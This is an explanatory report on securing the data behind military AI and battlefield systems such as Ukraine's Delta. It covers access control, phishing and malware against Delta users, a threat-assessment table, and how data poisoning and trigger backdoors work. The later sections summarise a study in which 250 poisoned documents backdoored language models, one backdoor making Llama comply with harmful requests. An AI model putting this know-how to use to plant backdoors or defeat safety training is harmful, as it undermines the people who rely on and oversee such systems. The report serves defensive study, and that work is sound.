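# Protecting the data behind military AI and battlefield management systems while keeping it usable

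## How military AI uses data and why protection conflicts with access

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does some of the work of soldiers and analysts, such as spotting vehicles in drone video, sorting intelligence reports or proposing which unit should respond to a threat. Most of it uses machine learning. To build a program that recognises tanks, for example, engineers give it many labelled images rather than a set of rules, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers closely match the labels. The result is called a model, and its answers will be poor if the examples were poor. In the field, the model also needs new data to analyse, such as video and reports.

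An adversary can steal, alter or cut off both the data used to train a military model and the data units share in battle. Armies can respond by restricting access to the data. But a model improves only if many people contribute examples and correct mistakes, and a target report is of little use unless it reaches the crew that could act on it.

### From a drone's camera to a marker on a map

The steps that carry data from collection through labelling, storage, sharing and training to use in the field make up a data pipeline. At its far end there is often a battlefield management system: software that combines reports and sensor data into a shared picture and helps commanders plan and give orders. Ukraine's Delta is one such system, which according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* gives units a real-time view of the battlefield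 and lets them share information with each other and, when needed, with allies. Another is the US Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map from which a user can also order a strike, as the Washington research institute CSIS explains in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

Much of the work these systems replace is copying data. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the Maven project, recalled that people used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

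Andreasen (2026), in *Borrow What Works*, describes how drone video becomes a map marker in Delta, which he saw in use while serving with the US group that assists Ukraine. A reconnaissance drone films a field and sends the video to Vezha, the part of Delta that organises live video. One operator there may watch thirty feeds chosen from a much larger pool. Another program, Avengers, runs a trained model over the video and flags a probable vehicle. A person checks the flagged object and labels it only as specifically as the image allows, as a "howitzer" if that is clear and otherwise as a "car" or "unknown". The same person then publishes it to a layer of the map. Everyone with permission to view that layer sees a marker with the coordinates, time, image, source and reporting user's handle.

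*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, a New York Times report (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), describes a duty officer in an underground command post logging the coordinates of a Russian soldier. A diamond-shaped marker appeared for all nearby units, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air.

Avengers can flag a vehicle because its model was trained on many images of vehicles that people had labelled. To make these images, people pick still frames from stored footage, draw a box around each vehicle and record what it is. *The Battle with Data* (Whitty, 2022), a US Marine's introduction for fellow officers, explains that the model then classifies an image, compares its answer with the human label, and adjusts itself to reduce the error over many examples. Whitty argues that human labels are the scarce part because, while the internet offers huge numbers of labelled birds and stop signs,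 somebody has to label the output of military sensors specially. Maven itself began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that Ukraine now has millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights.

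Those annotated frames are training data, the examples from which a model learns. The live video that Avengers scans is operational data, which a fielded system takes in and acts on. The distinction matters to defenders because faults in the two spread differently. A falsified live image misleads whoever is looking at that place at that time, but enough falsified training examples change the model, which is copied to every unit that uses it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five partner agencies, explains that a model learns its decision rules from its training examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can change the rules.

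The two kinds of data overlap in practice. Ukraine's defence ministry has reported, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?*, that the country's unmanned systems produce more than 50,000 video streams a month and that new data are used to train models every day. When an operator corrects a marker from "lorry" to "launcher", the correction may later become a training label. The NSA and its partners therefore want new data and user feedback that enter a model to get the same protection as the original training set.

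### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists protect three properties of information: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The US government standard *FIPS 199* (NIST, 2004) defines loss of confidentiality as unauthorised disclosure of information, loss of integrity as its unauthorised modification or destruction, and loss of availability as disruption of access to it or of its use. The standard does not formally apply to classified information or national security systems, but its definitions also fit military data.

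Confidentiality fails when someone copies a labelled image set and gives it to the enemy. The images show which vehicles an army can recognise, from what angles and in what weather, and therefore which vehicles the army has rarely seen. If the set includes the army's own vehicles, the enemy can train a detector on them. Whitty wants US forces to keep an organised record of each time an adversary may have observed their equipment or obtained data about it, because they can't erase what the adversary has collected. They can only change the equipment itself, for instance by repainting an aircraft in a slightly different shade.

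An altered label is a failure of integrity, and it is harder to notice than a missing or unreadable file. Suppose someone with permission to edit the dataset changes "missile launcher" to "lorry" on several thousand images. Every image is still there and still opens, but a model trained on the set may miss launchers in the field and give its operators no warning. This is called data poisoning when an attacker does it to influence what the model learns, but a tired labeller can do similar damage by accident.

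Availability fails most plainly when jamming, a dead server or a lost connection stops a video feed. According to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, Delta's designers put its data on cloud servers in foreign countries, where Russian strikes cannot easily reach it, but this made users at the front dependent on an internet connection, which Starlink satellites now mostly supply. When a connection breaks, the screen may also keep showing a vehicle's last marker after the vehicle has driven away, and Andreasen warns that a stale coordinate can send a fully working drone to the wrong place.

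These properties conflict even when no one outside the army wants access. Storing copies of a data set in ten places makes it hard to destroy but gives a thief more places to try. Cutting off a suspicious user immediately protects confidentiality, but if the suspicion was wrong, it can leave a crew without its map in the middle of a fight.

### Classification, clearance and need to know

The rules that states had for secret information long before machine learning also apply to military AI. Classification marks information according to how much harm its disclosure could do. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance is an official judgement, usually made after a background check, that a person may handle information up to a certain level. Under the need-to-know rule, people with clearance may see classified data only if their job requires it. A submarine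 analyst with a Top Secret clearance, for example, may not browse drone video of a land battle. Before foreigners can see the information, a government must also decide that it may release it to their country.

Armies enforce many access restrictions with separate networks, so people without access to a network can't see anything on it. Andreasen's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a target report that goes onto SIPRNet, the US military's network for information up to Secret. The company commander, coalition partner or drone crew that needs the report may have no SIPRNet terminal or account, or no right to receive the report. Soldiers get around such gaps with voice calls, screenshots and coordinates typed in by hand, which takes time and introduces errors.

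The NSA and its partners also say that the output of an AI system should generally have the same classification as its input. Applied strictly, this rule makes a map marker Secret if it draws on one Secret source, even when an uncleared crew badly needs it. Classification also restricts training. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said his department cannot use computing power from commercial data centres to train a model on a classified data set.

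Delta's designers rely more on verifying the user than on controlling the terminal. Users on phones, tablets and ordinary computers prove who they are, see only the layers their role permits, and can have their access revoked remotely if an unauthorized person gets hold of their device. Andreasen considers this arrangement better for the front line. He is also arguing that the US Army should license Delta, and he describes at length the harm of excluding users but gives no comparable account of the harm wide access has done to Ukraine. That harm is hard for anyone to assess because the theft of data may never be detected, whereas the benefit of a faster strike is visible the same day.

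### What wider access gains and what it risks

In an invented example, an army has trained a vehicle detector on 1,000,000 labelled drone images from 20 of its units. A contractor wants to use the images to build a better model, and two allied forces want them to train their own detectors. The figures are also invented, and this report will reuse the example wherever a real one would be too secret or too complicated.

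The army has good reasons to say yes. Whitty says good data includes images from diverse sources and varied circumstances, and that too many similar images can leave a model unable to handle anything new. If most of the 20 units fly over dry plains in summer, the detector may do badly in a snowy forest, and an ally that trains in snowy forests has the missing images. More users also mean more people who notice when the detector is wrong. Even systems used in war miss targets. Ukraine's defence ministry says Avengers detects about 70 per cent of the enemy equipment visible in video, which leaves about 30 per cent for humans to find. That figure doesn't measure how often the software flags something harmless.

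Speed is the other gain. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from reporting an enemy position to firing the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. This is one officer's estimate, and other things besides Delta changed in those years, but the gain in speed helps explain why armies keep adding users. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to Mazol.

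Each addition is also another place where data can leak or change. Suppose that each party holding a full copy of the million images has a 1 per cent chance of having it stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance that at least one copy is stolen that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 18 per cent if each of the 20 units keeps a copy, and about 21 per cent if the contractor and the two allies do too.

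The benefit of wider access can be calculated the same way. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of spotting a wrong label, the chance that at least one of five independent reviewers spots it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. Giving more people access therefore makes errors more likely to be found, but it also makes theft more likely.

In practice, data holders are neither equally risky nor independent of one another, which weakens both calculations. One careless contractor can pose a greater risk than twenty careful units, and a flaw in software that all of them use could expose every copy on the same day. Reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same errors. Different kinds of access also carry different risks. Someone with read-only access to the images can leak them or report a wrong label, but cannot change one. A developer may not need a copy at all. Ukraine already lets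 outside companies train models on footage that they cannot take away. The severity of the conflict therefore depends on what each party may do with the data as well as on how many parties there are.

Robert Shaffer, deputy director of intelligence at US Space Command, described the same problem from the user's side in GovCIO Media's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*. He said his toughest challenge was adoption, by which he meant running AI in the right enclave (a closed, monitored computing environment) while still giving it the material it needs.

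Protection and access have some goals in common. Availability is one of the three properties that security protects, so a data set that no authorised person can reach is a security failure even if no enemy caused it. Access can also protect integrity. An officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the Delta record of a Russian howitzer. It listed the time of the first sighting, the number of attacks on the gun and the units that had made them, so that the next unit would not waste a strike on a gun already out of action. Each record also keeps its image and source, so a reader who doubts it can look at the evidence and ask the person who reported it.

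This works only if readers check the data. If ten units copy a mistaken marker onto their own maps, it looks ten times as well confirmed. But in the invented army, an allied analyst who knows winter camouflage might quickly see that a snow-covered launcher is labelled as a lorry in 300 of the million images. The 20 units that supplied the images had missed the error, and she could not have caught it without access to the set.

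## Finding where an adversary could reach the data

A threat assessment lists the places where an adversary could read, change or remove data, and rates how much harm that would do in each place. An army needs one before it buys any protection, because an enemy may find it easiest to reach data that the army doesn't guard most closely.

### Who can write and who can read

The first step is to list every data set and feed. For the invented vehicle detector, the obvious entry is the million labelled drone images. The list also needs the public photographs that the engineers added of vehicles the 20 units had rarely filmed, and the commercial model they started from, which a company had already trained on everyday images before the engineers trained it further on their own. It should include the batches of images sent to contractors for labelling, the live drone video from the field, and the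 phones and tablets on which crews see the results. Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, in December 2025, names sensors, communication links and the points where armies store and label data as likely targets. Comparing the inventory with these targets is a useful way to find gaps.

The assessor notes beside each item who can write to it (add, change or delete) and who can read it. The names should come from the system's real accounts, because a policy may allow five editors while the server has thirty, including a sergeant who left two years ago. Some people can influence the data without an account. For example, anyone can post a photograph that the engineers later download, and the enemy can affect a drone's live video by choosing what to park in the camera's view.

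One person may control all the data of a particular kind, so counting accounts isn't enough. Suppose 40 labellers share the million images equally, 25,000 each, and 2,000 of the images show missile launchers. If the contractor hands out images at random, each labeller sees about 50 of the launcher images. If the contractor sorts the work by vehicle type to save time, one labeller may handle all 2,000 and be able to change every launcher label, despite having access to only a fortieth of the set.

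The assessor then ranks possible attackers by the access they would start with. An outsider has no account and must trick somebody, or plant material where the army will collect it. A supplier, such as the labelling firm or the maker of the commercial model, delivers something that the army loads willingly. An insider already has an account. A state intelligence service has the money and patience to phish a password, place someone at a supplier or recruit an insider, so the assessor should assume it could attack from any of these positions.

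Finally, the assessor rates the consequences of theft, alteration and loss separately. FIPS 199, the US standard that defines those harms, uses the ratings low, moderate and high. The ratings below, like the army, are invented.

| Data or feed | Who can write to it | Who can read it | Attacker with the easiest access | Theft | Alteration | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Million labelled images | Data set staff and the 20 units | The same people; later perhaps an outside developer and two allies | Insider | High | High | Moderate |
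| Batches sent out for labelling | The contractors' labellers and supervisors | The same people | Supplier | Moderate | High | Low |
| Public photographs | Anyone who posts online | Anyone | Outsider | Low | Moderate | Low |
| Commercial starting model | The company and its own suppliers | The company's customers | Supplier | Low | High | Low |
| Live drone video | Drone crews; the enemy, by staging what the camera sees | Command posts with permission | Outsider | High | High | High |
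| Phones and tablets at the front | Their users; the makers of the apps | Their users; anyone holding an unlocked device | Outsider with a stolen password or a fake update | High | Moderate | Moderate |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Losing the main image set is only a moderate harm because the units keep copies, so training would stop for weeks rather than permanently. Anyone can get the public photographs, but an enemy with a list of the ones the army chose could work out which vehicles the army had too few pictures of. If those photographs are the only examples of a rare launcher, altering them deserves a high rating.

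It makes sense to start with the rows where the harm is high and the attacker needs little. For this army, those are the live video and the phones. The labelling firm and the commercial model come next. Multiplying a likelihood score by a consequence score, as many organisations do, would give false precision here, because nobody has figures for how often anyone poisons military data.

The assessment fails when it goes out of date, for example when a new ally gets an account, or when a unit copies the images to a spare server for an exercise and forgets about the copy. A name that appears in the access log but not in the table is a sign of this, so someone should compare the two every month and whenever a partner joins.

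### What intruders have reached in Ukraine

Ukraine has an unusually full public record of attempts to get into battlefield systems, largely because its national computer emergency team, CERT-UA, publishes warnings. Security Affairs reports that on 17 December 2022 a defence ministry centre told CERT-UA that someone was sending malicious messages to users of Delta. The messages, sent from a ministry employee's hijacked email account and through messaging apps, urged people to update their Delta certificates, the digital files that prove a user's identity. Anyone who followed the instructions installed two programs that steal documents, emails and browsing data, according to The Record's *Military operations software in Ukraine was hit by Russian hackers*.

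The ministry said it had stopped this attack at the preparation stage, and The Record, which had first reported that hackers breached the software, corrected its story to say they had only targeted it. In an earlier attack, in August 2022, attackers built a fake Delta site and obtained the data of one user who logged in to it, a Delta developer told The Record. In early November hackers used the hijacked Instagram page of Valerii Zaluzhny, then head of the armed forces, to announce that they had broken into Delta, though they had gained only limited access to its information. Most public information about the damage comes from Delta's side, which has a reason to play it down, or from the hackers, who have a reason to exaggerate it.

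A single stolen password gives whoever holds it the owner's rights. If the owner is allowed to publish markers on the map, that person could publish false ones under the owner's name. The table therefore rates alteration through field devices as moderate rather than low.

In August 2023 security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand described malware on Android devices that the Ukrainian military used. The *Infamous Chisel Malware Analysis Report* (2023), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, links it to Sandworm, a group that the five countries trace to Russian military intelligence. About once a day the malware searched an infected device for documents, pictures, message databases and map files, and sent them out. It copied every file from the folders of chosen apps, including some military apps, and looked for new configuration files every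 ten minutes. It also collected location data and stored passwords, scanned the local network for other devices and gave its operators remote access.

Infamous Chisel changed the phones it infected by replacing a legitimate system program, whose normal work it passed along so that nothing seemed wrong. But CISA describes it as stealing military data, not altering it. *Targeting of Ukrainian armed forces planning operations system with Infamous Chisel* (2023), an entry in the Council on Foreign Relations' list of state cyber operations, also classes it as espionage, apparently aimed at military plans. An operator with remote access could have altered files too, so a defender should assume the enemy can write to an infected phone, whether or not anyone has done so.

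Later campaigns have used much the same methods. Bukvy's *Ukrainian military companies deal with a new wave of phishing attacks* describes false invitations to a conference on moving Ukraine's defence industry to NATO standards. They came from a group that has also targeted Delta and two other military programs, Teneta and Kropyva. Such invitations would appeal to suppliers, and attackers can sometimes reach the data more easily through them than through the army. From October to December 2025, hackers linked to the Kremlin posed as charities to spy on members of Ukraine's forces, according to The Record's *Kremlin-linked hackers pose as charities to spy on Ukraine's military*.

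Several of the 2026 cases exploited the habit of updating software promptly. Cybersecurity Help's *CERT-UA warns of phishing campaign using GitHub and malware* reports that, from January, attackers sent emails in the name of government bodies pressing people to update mobile apps that serve both civilian and military systems. In March and April attackers used the messaging app Signal to send drone pilots a supposed update to their software. It installed AgingFly, a program that can copy files, record keystrokes and run commands on the victim's computer, according to 24 Канал's *Українські лікарні та операторів дронів атакують за допомогою нового віруса AgingFly*. In May attackers exploited fear of hackers instead, with emails headed as an urgent warning of an unauthorised login to Delta. The emails told users to change their password and sent them to a copy of Delta's login page, Компьютерное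 Обозрение's *Хакери намагаються викрасти облікові дані системи Delta під виглядом Держспецзв'язку* reports. It is unclear from CERT-UA's warning whether anyone fell for it. By July a Sandworm subgroup was using false "prove you are human" windows and fake apps to reach data on Windows and Android devices, according to ThaiCERT's *UAC-0145 Hackers Use ClickFix Technique and Fake Applications to Target Users* (2026).

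The largest alleged theft is also the least certain. Lenta.ru's *Хакер заявил о взломе военной системы ВСУ* reported on 18 November 2026 that a pro-Russian hacker called PalachPro claimed to have broken into Delta and accessed soldiers' personal data and the positions of units. The Russian tabloid KP.RU's *Хакер взломал данные ВСУ* presents the break-in as fact and adds call signs, phone numbers and drone reconnaissance to the list of stolen data. Both stories rely on what PalachPro told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, and Ukraine does not appear to have confirmed or denied them. If the claim is true, the loss is much more serious than that of one password in 2022. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU* reported that the defence minister had ordered Delta's use at every level of the armed forces, and putting more of an army's data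 into one system increases how much a single break-in can expose.

There appears to be no public report that any of these intruders altered a target record, a label or a training image. This is some evidence that spies have mostly wanted to read the data, but only weak evidence that nobody has altered it, because a changed label can pass for a mistake. UNN's *Hackers are changing tactics and moving to long-term system access* reports that in the second half of 2025 CERT-UA saw attackers giving up quick thefts in favour of staying inside a network. This is a worry for data integrity, because an intruder who stays for months can learn which records people check, and so which could be altered with less risk of detection.

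### No confirmed case of a poisoned military model

Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that an adversary poisoned the training data of a military model in use. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of his four main cases involves a fielded military model. Two are real incidents. In 2016, users quickly redirected the behaviour of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, by talking to it. The Pravda network, which has links to Russia, has placed manipulated material in open sources such as Wikipedia, though Hershkovitz says only that this material "may" later enter training data or a model's answers. The other two cases come from research on large public data sets and on a model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin.

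Military laboratory evidence exists, but it is further from battlefield conditions than the warnings suggest. *Negative, suppression is VOID*, a master's paper at the US Marine Corps Command and Staff College, worked out how an adversary might use poisoning or deceptive inputs and then tried both on simulated data. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was similarly careful in describing SABER, its programme on the security of battlefield AI. It said research had confirmed the "theoretical risks" of poisoning, according to the text reprinted in Lifeboat Foundation's *SABER securing artificial intelligence for battlefield effective robustness* (2025).

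The other sources offer warnings and hypothetical scenarios. Jennifer Swanson, a US Army software official, said in remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2024) that poisoned data would do far more harm in some uses than in others, and that her team spent most of its time on the more harmful ones. Arif imagines a poisoned sonar model that confuses friendly and hostile ships. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon*, published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at West Point, proposes that the United States poison its adversaries' data and argues that it could do so lawfully. A defender may reasonably assume that other countries' officers are writing similar proposals, though this one isn't evidence that anyone has carried out such an attack.

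The lack of a public case could mean that attacks are rare, that they fail or that they stay hidden. Hershkovitz warns that screening tools struggle with poisoned examples that look valid, and that a manipulation can lie dormant until a crisis. An army that found a manipulation would also have good reason not to disclose it. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to hide objects from US military AI and found many infeasible in practice, because the attacker would need too much knowledge and an unrealistic way of delivering the attack. They studied ways of fooling a finished model rather than poisoning its training data, so their finding doesn't apply directly to poisoning. But a poisoner also has to know something about the target's data and get material into it, and an army that wants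 to hide a launcher can use a camouflage net instead.

This is a reason for the invented army to keep "high" in the alteration column, which records harm, without treating a poisoned data set as the year's most likely event. Its next intrusion is much more likely to begin with a soldier tapping on a fake update.

### How new the danger is

Specialists disagree on whether attacks on AI data are a new kind of danger or a familiar one with higher stakes. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* concludes that military AI brings no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability compared with existing cyber risks. Working with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, its researchers looked for emerging trends, interviewed experts, held a closed workshop in Washington and modelled future scenarios. Adversaries can steal a model, poison its data, fool its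 sensors or damage the cables and data centres behind it. The stakes rise once commanders rely on AI, because interference may then affect whether NATO can see, decide and act under pressure. The researchers also judged people to be more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power, since people fall for phishing and lose skills they hand over to machines.

This is expert judgement rather than measurement, but it fits the Ukrainian record, in which attackers repeatedly reached data by deceiving its users. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* similarly says that some of the methods are not unique to AI. It adds that a cyber attack often takes less expertise and money than designing and training the system it targets.

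Hershkovitz accepts that data poisoning has precursors, including propaganda edits to Wikipedia and the rigging of search results, but he considers it distinct because it needs no break-in. A conventional cyber operation usually has to get into a protected system, and propaganda has to reach and persuade a person. A poisoner may only have to leave corrupted material where a future model will collect it, and the person misled by that model may never see the material itself. Hershkovitz reaches this view by dividing AI into data, algorithms and applications and tracing how a fault in one spreads to the others.

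The Atlantic Council and Hershkovitz disagree less than they seem to, because the Council mostly describes the consequence columns of the table, while Hershkovitz describes the column for who can write. His argument is strongest for the public photographs, which anyone can supply. It is weaker for the million drone images, because an outsider would still need access through a password, a labeller or a supplier to change their labels. For the commercial model, its strength is somewhere in between. Someone could corrupt the model without touching the army's network, but buyers of ordinary software have long faced the same problem with their suppliers' updates.

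How exposed an army is to poisoning without a break-in depends largely on how much outside material it uses. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* points out that systems which help commanders decide generally work better with more data, which encourages armies to mix commercial and open sources with their own. It also recounts how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese merchant ship after an AI system, drawing on intercepted signals and open sources, led analysts to believe wrongly that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with the data, but an adversary could try to cause a similar mistake by planting false information in open sources.

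RAND Europe, a research institute, used five scenarios to study how attacks on military AI could affect relations between states. The British foreign ministry commissioned the study, RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which came out on 29 September 2026. RAND's *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems* reports its finding that Britain's defence becomes less credible if allies and enemies merely believe its AI is easy to tamper with. Attacks on military AI may also make attacking easier relative to defending. Where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, an attack on the conventional side could accidentally hit the nuclear side. Scenarios can show how such a chain of events might unfold, but not how likely it is.

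A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), notes that civilian companies own much of the computing and telecommunications that command now depends on, and that the armed forces do not directly control it. The army may therefore be unable to get a complete list of who can reach its feeds, which would make the table harder to fill in.

The Atlantic Council and RAND Europe agree that an attack can be hard to tell from an ordinary failure, which matters at every level from a crew to a cabinet. Suppose the invented detector begins to miss launchers in one valley. The cause may be snow, a tired labeller or an enemy. RAND recommends reviews after significant attacks to establish the cause. A government that wrongly blames an enemy may retaliate for a fault in its own software. The threat assessment can't establish the cause, but investigators can use it to see which 40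 people could have changed the launcher labels and whether any of them handled all 2,000.

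## How poisoned training data changes a model

Suppose the labeller who handled all 2,000 launcher images in the invented army deliberately changed some of the labels. The damage to the detector depends on how training turns labels into a model and on what else the attacker could change.

### Training as a search for the smallest average error

A model's answers depend on its parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Engineers write all of them together as θ, and the model's answer to an image x as f_θ(x). A loss function L measures how far this answer is from the label y. It is near zero when the model confidently gives the labelled answer and large when it confidently gives another. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss over all N examples as small as possible:

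θ* = the θ that minimises (1/N) × Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The sign Σ means adding up the losses for every example i from 1 to N. Nothing in the formula depends on whether a label is true. If somebody has labelled a launcher "lorry", the correct answer raises the loss and the wrong one lowers it. When p is the share of poisoned examples, the quantity that training minimises has two parts:

(1 − p) × (average loss on clean examples) + p × (average loss on poisoned examples)

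*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors in object detectors, describes a typical attack with a similar sum, with one part for clean images and one for altered images. The trained model is a compromise between the two parts, as a small example shows.

Suppose a model tells friendly vehicles from enemy ones by a single measured feature. The 100 friendly examples average 2 and the 100 enemy examples average 8, so the model divides them at the midpoint, 5. Computing each average is a simple case of the formula, because an average is the number with the smallest mean squared distance from the examples. An attacker then adds 25 examples with the value 8 and the label "friendly". This raises the friendly average to (100 × 2 + 25 × 8) / 125 = 3.2 and moves the dividing line to 5.6, so the model now classifies enemy vehicles with values between 5 and 5.6 as friendly.

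An engineer could easily miss this. Suppose the real vehicles in each group are spread around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. Before the attack, the model mistook 2.3 per cent of enemy vehicles for friendly ones, and the same share of friendly vehicles for enemies. After the attack, it mistakes 5.5 per cent of enemy vehicles for friendly ones, but only 0.8 per cent of friendly vehicles for enemies. If the two groups are equally large, overall accuracy falls by less than one percentage point, although the model misses more than twice as many enemy vehicles.

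Adding clean data weakens this attack. With 1,000 clean examples of each kind, the same 25 additions would move the line only to about 5.07. But suppose the 25 poisoned vehicles also carry an orange panel, which no vehicle in the clean data has. If the model has a parameter that affects its output only when a panel is present, it can learn that a panel means "friendly" without raising its loss on any clean example, whether there are 200 or two million. The panel still has to appear often enough during training for the model to learn the rule.

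### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can change

The shifted line is an example of poisoning aimed at one kind of object. An attacker may instead want to make the model worse at everything, perhaps by scrambling labels, so that its users stop trusting it. According to *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this usually takes access to much more of the data than a targeted attack, which can succeed with a few well-chosen examples. Broad poisoning is also easier to notice, because almost any test will show the loss of accuracy.

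The orange panel is the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the trigger is present. A detector with a backdoor can pass an ordinary test because none of the test vehicles carries the trigger. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) covers three errors a trigger can cause in a detector, which are mislabelling an object, failing to report it, and reporting objects that aren't there. On a map, these errors would appear as a launcher marked as a lorry, a launcher with no marker, or markers in an empty field.

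An enemy can also deceive a model in use without touching its training data, which specialists call evasion. A camouflage net over a launcher is a simple case. A pattern painted on the roof could have the same effect if it is designed to exploit a weakness the model developed from untampered data. Retraining from scratch on correct labels removes the effect of poisoning, but may leave the model just as easy to fool with a net or a pattern. Poisoning and evasion can be hard to tell apart in the field, since a strange patch on an enemy vehicle may be an attempt at evasion or the trigger of a backdoor.

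A poisoner's options also depend on access. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, distinguishes attacks that change labels from "clean-label" attacks, which change only the images. The dishonest labeller in the invented army can easily change labels. Somebody who posts photographs online in the hope that the army will download and label them can change only the images, and those changes must be slight enough for the labellers to overlook but strong enough to affect training. Liezenga and colleagues consider the clean-label case more realistic because the attacker needs less access.

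Some attackers may be able to poison training data without access to where it is stored. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) uses simulation to test a backdoor in software that recognises how a radio signal carries its information. The attack distorts signals before they are transmitted, so any recording of them already contains the false pattern. An army that trains such software on intercepted enemy signals might therefore add poisoned data to its own training set.

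### The 250-document study

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs many more documents to poison a large language model than a small one. Researchers had assumed so because they described attacks mainly by the share of training text that was poisoned, and larger models train on more text. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

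The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, so the data sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each data set at random places. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents, 72 in all.

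The researchers implanted a harmless behaviour. The model was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Anthropic explains that the team chose this partly because they could measure it directly, while many other backdoors, such as one that makes a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training. The researchers gave the models 300 test texts with and without the phrase and compared the perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is) of the outputs. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

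The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection.

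Souly and colleagues then checked whether the result held for another behaviour by teaching Pythia, a partly trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The same was true of fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further for a particular job. Here the backdoor made the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 per cent, in datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

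The panel example suggests one reason for this, which is that training on clean text that never contains the trigger does little to make the model unlearn it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. But 250 is not a universal threshold. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

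Later training also weakened some of the backdoors. Further training on clean text slowly reduced the German backdoor in Pythia. When the Llama model was trained on all its poisoned examples first and then on 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. The researchers also imitated safety training by giving models German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30 per cent, and a larger set nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the examples targeted the implanted behaviour, which a real defender may not know. The researchers did not establish whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the full training that companies do before releasing a model, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

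Larger models may be easier to poison. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen et al., 2025) tested 24 language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned fine-tuning data more quickly. The Gemma-2 family seemed to show the opposite trend.

The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* says the 250-document result suggests that poisoning may be easier than people had believed. Anthropic agrees, but argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into the training set at all, rather than the number of documents needed, because an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. The company also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, which earlier researchers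 found harder to implant.

### Why 250 documents do not mean 250 images

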